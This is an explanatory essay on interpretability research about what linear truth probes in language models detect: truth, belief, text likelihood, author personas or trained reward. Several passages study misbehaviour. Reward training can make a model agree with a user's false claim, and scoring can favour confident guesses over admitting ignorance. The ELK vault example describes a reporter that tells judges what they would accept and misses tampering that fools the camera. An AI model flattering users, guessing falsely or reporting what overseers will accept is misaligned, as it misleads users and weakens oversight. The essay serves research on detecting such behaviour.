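Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes the philosophical case with three prompts. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A reader sees a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and the wording of a rhyme, but in each case the model estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The rhyme shows the difference, because someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

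Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model has no access to meanings, because a language pairs forms with meanings and training data contain only the forms. They say the model's output seems coherent because people automatically interpret fluent text as the work of someone with beliefs and intentions.

Shanahan thinks post-training changes little. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult, while a model trained on human preferences might choose "well-known politician". In his view, the second model still predicts words, but now it predicts words that raters would approve of.

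Part of this argument is about when to use the word "belief". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says this was his main concern and that he didn't mean a model is "just" a next-token predictor. He thinks the word applies to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot and check whether it is full of water. In his view, the word fits better as a system gains vision, the ability to run code or look up web pages, or a body. This criterion doesn't help much with truth probes, because the same activations could occur inside a chatbot or a robot.

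The 2022 paper also argues that a model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the text it predicts. If that were right, truth probes would have to be reading something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking the truth can help with prediction, in which case experiments are needed to find out whether a model does so. Shanahan accepts similar evidence about logic. He writes that we could fully trust a bare model's arguments only if someone reverse-engineered it and found a mechanism that reasons faithfully.

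### The words, the claim and the author

People use "the probe reads likelihood" to mean at least three things. The simplest is that the probe reads the probability of the exact words. By this measure, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is more probable than "Libya is the country within whose borders one finds Tripoli", although both make roughly the same claim. This version is the easiest to test and the least plausible, since such a probe should do badly on negated statements, where the model often gives false statements a higher log probability than true ones.

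Wording may still matter. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewrites statements to look progressively less like training text and measures how well probes still separate true from false. It tracks the change with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the words low probability on average. According to its subtitle, truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance". This doesn't show that probes read the probability of the words. A probe that did so would give all the strangely worded statements low scores, but it might still rank the true ones higher. True and false statements may instead become harder to separate because the model fails to recognise a familiar fact in unfamiliar wording.

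In another version of this view, the probe reads whether people commonly assert the claim, in whatever words. This accounts better for negation, because hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Mongolia, but it follows from something people often write. Ordinary test sets rarely separate common belief from truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that labelling mistakes can even favour common belief. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's science statements include the claim that humans have five senses, which is popular but not clearly true. If it is labelled "true", a probe for common belief will match the label better than a probe for truth.

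In the remaining version of this view, a probe might read whether the kind of author who seems to be writing would make the claim. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) might write that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy site InfoWars claims that contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Each claim is likely from one source and unlikely from the other. Such a probe would give the myth about brains a low score in a neuroscience textbook and a high one in an advertisement for a memory course, whereas a probe for common claims would give it a high score in both.

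### Truthful and untruthful personas

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why models appear to know what is true. It treats pretraining text as the work of many agents, each with its own beliefs and style. Agents who tend to be truthful also share other features, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and the paper calls a cluster of such agents a persona. A model that can infer from the start of a text that the writer belongs to a truthful persona will predict the rest better, even on a topic where its training data contained nothing by that author.

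In their first experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained linear probes on Alpaca's activations for each TruthfulQA question to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe scored about 65% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, which was better than guessing. Probing the end of the finished answer was only slightly better. The probes on the question could not have detected the truth of an answer that didn't exist yet, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that they picked up the question's style or a false presupposition. Truth probes usually score finished statements, but this result shows that activations can predict truthfulness before the model has made any claim.

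They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful answers reduced it to 10%. A quarter of the training examples worked about as well as the full set, which suggests that the model was switching to a persona it already had. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. But the right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "no", and the model could have learned this pattern instead. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

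Joshi and colleagues then trained small models on invented arithmetic so that they could control what the training text contained. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning, addition, and 1 under the false one, subtraction. Every equation began with an agent's name. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the others used it at most 20% of the time. In a second version, the operators an agent was truthful about varied from agent to agent, so there was no truthful persona to learn.

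The researchers trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the data contained a truthful persona, and their results varied widely when it didn't. Models also extended an agent's truthfulness to an operator they had never seen that agent use, but only when the data contained a truthful persona.

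Before answering, the models seemed to compute both the true and the false answer. For the least truthful agent, a probe could read the true answer from the activations with 93% accuracy and the false answer with 96%. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached 48% and 25%. The models may then choose the answer that suits the agent. If so, a probe that predicts whether the answer will be true would be reading this choice.

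This arithmetic is a limited model of truth. In the probing experiment, half the agents were truthful, and the researchers chose at random which meaning of an operator counted as true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would have left the training data much the same, so the models learned that there were two groups of agents but had no basis in the data for treating one as right. Real text is probably less symmetrical, because reliable sources agree with one another and mistakes often differ.

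### How predicting text can produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* builds on the persona hypothesis but assumes only that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, without any cues from authors' names or style. As evidence, the researchers examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened, according to the article. About 2% of the events were marked as certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is indirect support at best, because an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains a "false" event but no false claim.

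The toy data consist of four-token sequences, each with a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One sequence might stand for "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". For each sequence, the researchers make one random draw. With probability ρ they keep both attributes correct, and otherwise they replace each with a random one. The subjects don't depend on the draw, so when the model predicts the second attribute, its only clue to the outcome is whether the first was correct.

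Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and there are ten possible attributes. A random attribute is correct one time in ten, so the first claim is correct with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it is correct, the sequence is probably a truthful one:

P(truthful sequence | first claim correct) = 0.8 / 0.82 ≈ 0.976

The second attribute is then correct with probability 0.976 + 0.024 × 0.1 ≈ 0.978. If the first claim is wrong, the attributes must be random.

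| What the model registers about the first claim | Probability of the correct second attribute | Probability of each of the nine wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| It is correct | 0.978 | 0.002 |
| It is wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A model that ignores the first claim has an average penalty of 1.25 bits on the second attribute. One that checks the first claim brings this down to 0.78 bits. With a very large number of attributes, the saving approaches the entropy of ρ:

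H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is largest, at 1 bit, when half the sequences are truthful.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer model on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the sequences truthful. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after a false first claim. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false claim. The model can't compare a claim with a fact it hasn't memorised, which would explain this order. The delay may reflect how little there was to gain, since the entropy H(0.99) is only 0.08 bits. The truth direction appeared even later with 99.9% truthful sequences, and never appeared with 100%.

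### Why normalisation matters in the toy model

The model checks the first claim by subtraction. Its attention mechanism mixes the vectors for the subject and the attribute, and the learned weights contrast the attribute it expects with the one it sees. In a simplified version of the model, with equal weights within each pair of terms, the result is:

remainder = β × (expected attribute − stated attribute) + α × (subject that the stated attribute fits − stated subject)

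For "capital of France, Paris", both brackets are zero. For "capital of France, Rome", the remainder contains both Paris minus Rome and Italy's capital minus France's. Every false claim leaves a remainder, but the remainders point in many directions, so the false claims are scattered around the true ones and no linear probe can separate the two.

Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, solves this. If every activation has a shared component of length 1, and a false claim adds a remainder of length 1 at right angles to it, then a true claim's activation has length 1 and a false claim's has length √2. After the model divides each activation by its length, the shared component is 1 for true claims and about 0.71 for false ones, so a linear probe can read truth from the size of that component. The same step helps with prediction, because after a true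 claim the model divides by a smaller number, which leaves a stronger signal for the second attribute and makes the model more confident. The researchers proved that, in the simplified model, true and false claims aren't linearly separable at the first attribute without normalisation. In the trained model, too, a linear probe worked only on activations taken after this step.

### Evidence from real models

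The researchers next trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on English sentences, pairing true statements with true ones and false with false, and saw the same two phases. They then tested whether Llama-3-8B, a model trained on real text, was sensitive to earlier falsehoods. When a sentence about the language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Steering the model towards truth along the difference of means tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

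Evidence from versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training is more mixed. Researchers measured how many facts the model had memorised and trained a probe to tell whether the surrounding sentences were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

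Memorisation was faster at first, but the truth signal grew alongside it instead of appearing suddenly afterwards. The researchers also found no evidence that layer normalisation produced the signal in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows one way predicting text can lead to a truth direction, and larger models probably develop one differently. The results for Llama-3 suggest that the incentive may still be the same.

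### Belief or a reliable author

The toy model is a counterexample to the claim that a text predictor's mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth, but "true" in the toy data means the attribute that most often follows a subject. If the training data had usually given Rome as France's capital, the model would have treated Rome as correct. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that truth directions follow common claims. A variation could test this by giving some subjects a myth that untruthful sequences always repeat, and making those sequences the majority for those subjects. A direction that follows common claims would classify the myth as true, but one that follows reliable authors would not, because the model could recognise the untruthful sequences by their mistakes about other subjects.

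Belief is harder to separate from the version about authors. When a statement appears without context, a model may well treat it as coming from an ordinary, reliable source. Such a source would assert whatever the model has stored as correct, so both readings predict the same score. The toy model's truth variable also largely meets Harding's three conditions for a representation. It carries information about truth, the model uses it to set its confidence, and it can be wrong about a sequence, since an untruthful one occasionally has a correct first attribute by luck. The variable can carry information about truth even though it exists only because it improves prediction.

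It is less clear what the variable represents. After a false claim about France, the toy model becomes less confident about Churchill, but its stored fact about France stays the same. This fact seems a better candidate for a belief about France than the truth direction, which records whether the text matches that fact. Someone could still use a probe of the truth direction to find out what the model believes, provided that the direction doesn't also depend on who seems to be writing.

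Researchers can test this view by keeping the claim the same and changing the apparent author. If the probe reads belief, a true sentence should get the same score in an encyclopedia and in a list of conspiracy theories. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes a related case, in which instructions give the model a persona that privately holds a false belief. If the score changes, researchers also need to fit a new probe in the new context, because, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out, a truth probe can fail while truth remains linearly recoverable. If the new probe works, the information about truth is still there, but the old direction no longer tracks it.

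Reliable authors also write things they know are false. A physics textbook author may write that a rope has no mass because this makes the exercise easier. A probe for what such an author would write should score this sentence high, while a probe for belief should score it low.

Steering could provide further evidence. Suppose researchers push the activation for "Paris is in Egypt" towards truth. If this changes a belief, the model's travel advice should change too, as it did in the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If it changes the model's estimate of the author's reliability, the model should become more confident that the next sentence is correct, even if that sentence is about an unrelated subject. The steering result for Llama-3 looks more like the second effect, since it changed predictions about a new sentence. But the experiment steered every token in the layer, including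 those of the new sentence, so it doesn't show what steering a single claim would do.

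## The view that it reads what training rewards

On this view, a truth probe on a post-trained assistant detects which answers post-training favours. Raters usually prefer true answers to false ones, so the probe would look accurate on most questions. It would be wrong where raters prefer a false answer, such as one that agrees with a mistaken user.

### How reward changes the probability of an answer

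Developers who train a model with reward usually also penalise it for moving away from the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the language is known to be reasonable. Developers have often already fine-tuned the starting model on example replies, but the mathematics is the same if it is a base model.

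Suppose that the base model gives each possible answer y to a question the probability π₀(y), and that the answer earns the reward r(y). Training then looks for new probabilities π(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. The constant β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

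Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ. At the best set of probabilities, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the same condition holds for every answer:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) − λ = 0

Solving this for π(y) gives:

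π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r(y)/β).

For example, suppose a user insists that Haydn was born in Lisbon. The base model corrects the user with probability 0.70 and agrees with probability 0.30. Agreeing earns 1 more unit of reward than correcting, and β is 0.5. The weight of the true reply stays at 0.70, and the weight of the false one becomes 0.30 × exp(1/0.5), or about 2.22. The new probability of the true reply is:

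0.70 / (0.70 + 2.22) ≈ 0.24

The penalty stops the model from agreeing every time. If the reward is 0 for correcting and 1 for agreeing, the base model scores 0.30 on the quantity that training maximises. A model that always agrees has an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.40. The best compromise has an average reward of 0.76 and a penalty of 0.22, for a total of about 0.54. The result depends heavily on β.

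| β | Probability of the true reply after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 |

Truth doesn't appear in this calculation. If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, its probability would rise from 0.70 to about 0.95. Fan points out that the same objective covers training on human preferences and on automatic checks of correctness, which differ only in where r comes from. With a reliable checker, training pushes the model towards true answers. Fan also notes that practical algorithms only approximate this objective, so a real model might not end up at exactly 0.24.

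*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes the formula easier to interpret.

This 2022 paper treats the base model's probabilities as a prior and the reward term exp(r(y)/β) as evidence, so training works like a Bayesian update. Unlike ordinary evidence, the fact that raters like agreement bears only on which reply to give, not on what is true. Someone could take it fully into account without changing their mind about Haydn.

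The formula also implies a limit on what reward can change. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an answer with zero probability in the starting model can't gain any. Very improbable answers are nearly as hard to raise. With β at 0.5, an answer that starts at one in a million needs a reward advantage of about 6.9 to become as likely as one that starts near 1. In practice, training also has to sample an answer before it can reward it. A model that gives "Volvo Buses" less than once in 1,000 attempts may therefore go on answering "BMW" even if every rater would prefer the right answer. So a model's answers can differ from what it encodes even if training never rewarded falsehood.

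### Whether the encoded fact changes

The formula describes the probabilities of answers, and many different sets of weights could produce the same probabilities. Training might overwrite Haydn's birthplace in one model, which then agrees with a user who insists he was born in Lisbon. Another model might still encode the birthplace but have learned to agree with users who insist. Both receive the same reward and the same penalty on this question. They would differ on a neutral question about Haydn's birthplace, where raters who check facts prefer the truth, so training that includes neutral questions somewhat favors keeping the fact.

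Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether truth directions survive post-training. They used the difference of means to find one direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and another in its post-trained version, Instruct. The two directions were very similar. The team then used each direction to classify statements and steer verdicts in the Instruct model, always testing on a dataset not used to fit the direction. A steering effect of 1 means the model becomes certain of the opposite label.

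| Test statements | Accuracy, Instruct direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, Instruct direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
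| Assorted facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction works about as well as the Instruct model's own. The base model had no post-training, so its direction can't have picked up a reward signal from it. Reward therefore isn't needed to explain how probes classify these statements.

Post-training does change other directions. Du and colleagues also looked for the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Since the same method detects a difference where post-training has taught the model something new, the similarity of the truth directions is a real finding about truth.

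These experiments leave out the cases that matter most for the reward reading, where reward and truth conflict, because raters would approve of the true statements in every dataset. Du and colleagues also took their activations at the end of a prompt that asked for a TRUE or FALSE label, where the model is already preparing its output word. A direction could stay the same for plain statements and still fail in conversation, as Ying and colleagues' probes did on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user.

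### Likelihood and reward after training

Taking logarithms of the formula shows why likelihood and reward are hard to tell apart in an assistant:

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y) / β − log Z

The assistant's log probability for an answer is the base model's log probability plus the scaled reward, minus a constant shared by all answers to the question. A probe that followed the assistant's probabilities would therefore follow both the base model's probabilities and the reward.

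In principle, researchers can separate the two by running the same answer through both models. Rearranging the formula gives the reward, up to a constant:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

For the two replies about Haydn, the log ratios are about 0.93 and −1.07. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by β gives the reward gap of 1. Researchers could then check whether a probe's scores follow the base model's log probability, the log ratio or neither.

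The log ratio may estimate reward less well on real models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) used it to guide models through maths problems. At each paragraph the model wrote four possible continuations, and the one with the highest log ratio became the next step. This solved 63.5% of the problems on average across three models, while choosing at random solved 66.1%. The log ratio may be a poor estimate because training only approximates the formula, or because the reward for a whole answer doesn't divide neatly into steps.

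### What a model knows and what a judge would accept

Human judges can reward only what looks right to them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines what this could mean for a system that understands a situation better than its judges do. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a convincing fake. The predictor must somehow represent the swap to predict the video.

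Researchers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers for situations simple enough for them to understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and translates that into an answer people can understand. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

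| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera in an obvious way | No | No | No |
| Someone replaces it with a fake that no person could spot | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only situations like the first three, both reporters get every answer right, so training doesn't favour either. When the judges make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. If undetected tampering leads them to mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990.

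Better training data only partly solves the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person both tamper with the vault and supply the labels, so that the labels are right even when an onlooker would be fooled. This rules out a reporter that simulates the onlooker, but not one that simulates a more careful person who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. Rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state doesn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses this state only as a random seed, to pick one of the situations a human would consider consistent with the video.

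A truth probe is a very simple reporter that researchers also fit to human labels. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself, so it could act as a human simulator only if the model already computed what people would accept. Reward training creates an incentive to compute this, because an assistant that can predict its raters' verdicts can earn more reward. Pretraining creates a weaker incentive to compute something similar, because a base model has to predict what people write. The reward reading therefore overlaps with the version of the likelihood reading in which probes follow common claims.

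Researchers can test truth probes, unlike the reporter in the vault, on questions that most raters would get wrong but that specialists have settled. A probe that reads what an ordinary rater would accept should fail on these questions. Passing the test wouldn't rule out that a probe reads what specialists would accept, and nobody could check the probe on questions that no human can settle.

### When guessing earns more than admitting ignorance

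Reward can also favour falsehood when the judges know the right answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January.

 The real date is in autumn.

They explain such guesses by how people score models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect this from answering:

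p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is more than 0 whenever p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, c is 0 and guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above zero. Someone who guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even that guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit.

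They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. With this penalty as c, guessing raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

The argument is about benchmarks, and training may use a different form of reward. But developers want good benchmark results, and automatic checks of correctness often score answers the way benchmarks do. Kalai and colleagues also reprint results from GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. The formula for reward training predicts this kind of change, because if the base model's 0.70 was a good estimate of how often such an answer is right, the trained model's 0.24 can't be.

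This supports the reward reading less than it might seem to, because right-or-wrong scoring also encourages the model to track which answer is most likely to be right. Among definite answers, the one the model rates most likely to be true also has the highest expected reward. Ranking by probable truth and ranking by expected reward give different results only when a guess is compared with an admission of ignorance. If a model has no information about when Kalai was born, "I don't know his birthday" is true but gets no points, while "His birthday is 15 June" is probably false but has a small chance of getting one. A truth probe should score the admission higher, and a reward probe should score the guess higher.

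### A direction for being on the right track

A truth probe can read reward only if the model represents something like it. An answer is rewarded only when it is finished, so partway through, a forecast of the reward is the useful thing to represent. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect if it continues from there. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a forecast in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

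Jiang and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule. The player receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt and eventually works out the rule. In one example, the rule is to include a dash, and the player turns "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The dash is the decisive token, because the attempt is bound to succeed once it appears. For each conversation, they took the first paragraph written after the player worked out the rule and subtracted the mean activation before the decisive token from the mean activation after it. The value axis is the average of these differences over all the conversations.

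On 25 rules not used to build it, the axis distinguished tokens after the decisive one from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95. Tokens after the decisive one also come later in the paragraph, so position could explain some of this score. Results on other tasks are more informative. The model tried 455 questions from AIME, an American maths competition, and then answered whether its solution was correct. "Yes" scored higher on the axis than "no", and the order reversed when the question was whether the solution was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just respond to the word "yes". Scores also dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. On 225 programming problems, correct code tended to score higher than corrupted code, although the difference was smaller for subtle bugs than for shuffled lines.

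Steering along the direction changed the model's behaviour. Pushing activations towards high value made the model more likely to predict that an unfinished solution would turn out right, and less likely to backtrack. It also wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Pushing towards low value made it express doubt about its solutions, backtrack more and write long explanatory comments.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether training could change what scores highly. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. Before training, the preferred word scored highest on the value axis in 21% of trials, about what chance would produce. After training, it did so in 36.2%. The effect carried over to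 ordinary sentences containing the word. When a model had to use its preferred word in the names of functions and variables, it also wrote fewer code comments, as if it had become more confident about the programming.

An accordion is no truer an answer than a dolphin, so the training changed value without changing any obvious belief about the world. But it changed behaviour much more than value. The models went from picking the preferred word 27% of the time to 88%, yet in most trials some other word still scored higher on the axis. The axis seems to carry only part of what the models learned about which word to choose.

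Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, the boundary axis, by comparing paragraphs written after the player's first success with the successful paragraph. They interpret it as a general sense of how good something is, or how likely it is to please the user. After preference training, the preferred word scored higher on this axis in both the user's message and the model's reply, but it scored higher on the value axis only in the reply. When an option in the user's message was steered along the boundary axis, the model picked it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Steering along the value axis didn't raise the rate.

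This difference matters because many truth probes score statements that researchers put into the prompt. A probe on those statements would more likely pick up something like the boundary axis. The value axis is a better candidate for explaining probes on the model's own answers, since it appears to track how the model's own attempt is going.

### Neurons that predict a correct answer

Xu and colleagues define value more narrowly, as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from its current point. They trained a small neural network to predict this from the activations, then removed the network's least important inputs. The remaining inputs, which they call "value neurons", made up less than 1% of the numbers in an activation but predicted success about as well as the full set.

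They also found "dopamine neurons", which track how the forecast changes. If a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, the change is +0.4. If a mistake lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1, the change is −0.3. Brain cells that release dopamine respond to unexpected rewards in a similar way. In the experiment where models chose among four continuations, they solved 72.3% of the maths problems when a probe for this change guided the choice, and 67.3% when they were asked how likely each continuation was to be correct.

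To test whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one early layer.

| Test | Kind of task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

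Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy on MATH500 at 77.0%. Value neurons therefore matter for reasoning, but the model can recall facts about as well without them. If truth probes on simple facts depend on value neurons, setting those neurons to zero should make the probes fail, which would be easy to check.

The evidence that these neurons represent reward is weaker. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and note that some of the neurons may just have unusually large activations, in which case intervening on them could damage reasoning for other reasons. Before the model began its answer, value neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question. Much of the early prediction may therefore reflect how hard the question is. By the end of the answer, the neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8, so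 their activations carried more information about the answer by that point.

### Whether value and truth come apart

In maths and programming, an attempt succeeds mostly when it is correct. A model that believes its answer is right should also expect to succeed, so a direction that tracks success will separate right answers from wrong ones whether it encodes value or belief. Jiang and colleagues built the value axis from a game about dashes and other arbitrary rules, yet correct code still scored higher on it. Researchers who train a probe on right and wrong solutions could therefore find a direction for expected success and mistake it for a truth direction.

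The overlap may begin before any reward training. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained in a maze where some emoji earned reward and others punishment. The vectors computed for rewarded and punished moves pointed in nearly opposite directions. On tasks unrelated to the maze, steering with the punishment vector led to refusals, uncertainty and constant backtracking. The vectors had the same effects on models that had not been trained on the maze, which suggests that the training used an existing representation of how well things are going. They also tended to separate correct from incorrect answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, even among answers of similar confidence. A probe on a base model could therefore pick up something close to value, even though the model has had no post-training.

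Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between a value direction and a truth direction. Measuring the angle between them would be a start, but even directions at a wide angle can rank a set of answers in the same order if truth and success are correlated in that set. A better comparison would use cases where truth and success conflict. Jiang and colleagues' game could supply such cases if a new rule required the paragraph to include a false claim. After a player who knew the rule wrote that Paris is in Egypt, a value direction should score the following tokens higher and a truth direction should score them lower. Other researchers have created similar conflicts by writing prompts that award points for false answers and by training models to state falsehoods.

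Researchers could also test this view by using preference training to make a model favor the word "Peru" in lists of countries, then running a truth probe on "Tripoli is a city in Peru". If the probe's score rose, but the model still said that Tripoli was in Libya when asked directly, the probe would be picking up at least some of what training had rewarded.

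## Why accurate probes do not settle what is measured

Truth, belief, likelihood and reward agree on most simple statements, so high accuracy on such statements can't show which of these properties a probe reads. A probe is trained only on activations and labels. If truth and some other property agree on every training statement, labelling by either one produces the same labels, and the same training procedure produces the same probe. This is an identification problem, in which several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

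Test accuracy does little to show whether a probe tracks truth or common belief, even if the two disagree on a few test statements. Suppose they disagree on 5 of 1,000. A probe that tracked common belief perfectly would be 99.5% accurate as a truth probe, while a probe that tracked truth but was wrong about 2% of the statements would be only 98% accurate.

### Stand-ins for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a well-known failure in image recognition. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognise grass and sand instead of the animals, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a truth probe could similarly detect instead of truth. The table pairs some of these properties with statements that would show whether a probe relies on them.

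| What the probe might read | A statement where this differs from truth |
|---|---|
| True and contains no negation | "Paris is not in Mongolia" |
| True and in the style of Wikipedia | "Yeah, Tripoli's in Libya" |
| True and commonly believed | "Bulls are indifferent to the colour red" |
| True or believed by most Westerners | "The colour red makes bulls angry" |
| True or ambiguous | "France is hexagonal" |
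| True and easy to verify online | "Cleopatra owned a grey cat", if she did |

Researchers can test for some of these properties, for example by using negated sentences, on which probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail. Testing a probe on a new topic rules out features specific to the old one, but most of the properties in the table carry over between topics as easily as truth does.

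The statement about Cleopatra is a harder problem because nobody can label it, so it can't appear in a training or test set. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that labelled data must also leave out debatable claims, such as that a higher minimum wage increases unemployment. Labelled datasets therefore contain only statements that people can check, and within them "true" and "true and checkable" apply to the same statements.

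### Contrast-consistent search

One response is to train probes without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wanted a probe that wouldn't inherit human mistakes, and they thought truth has a logical structure that few other features in a language model share: if a statement is true, its negation is false.

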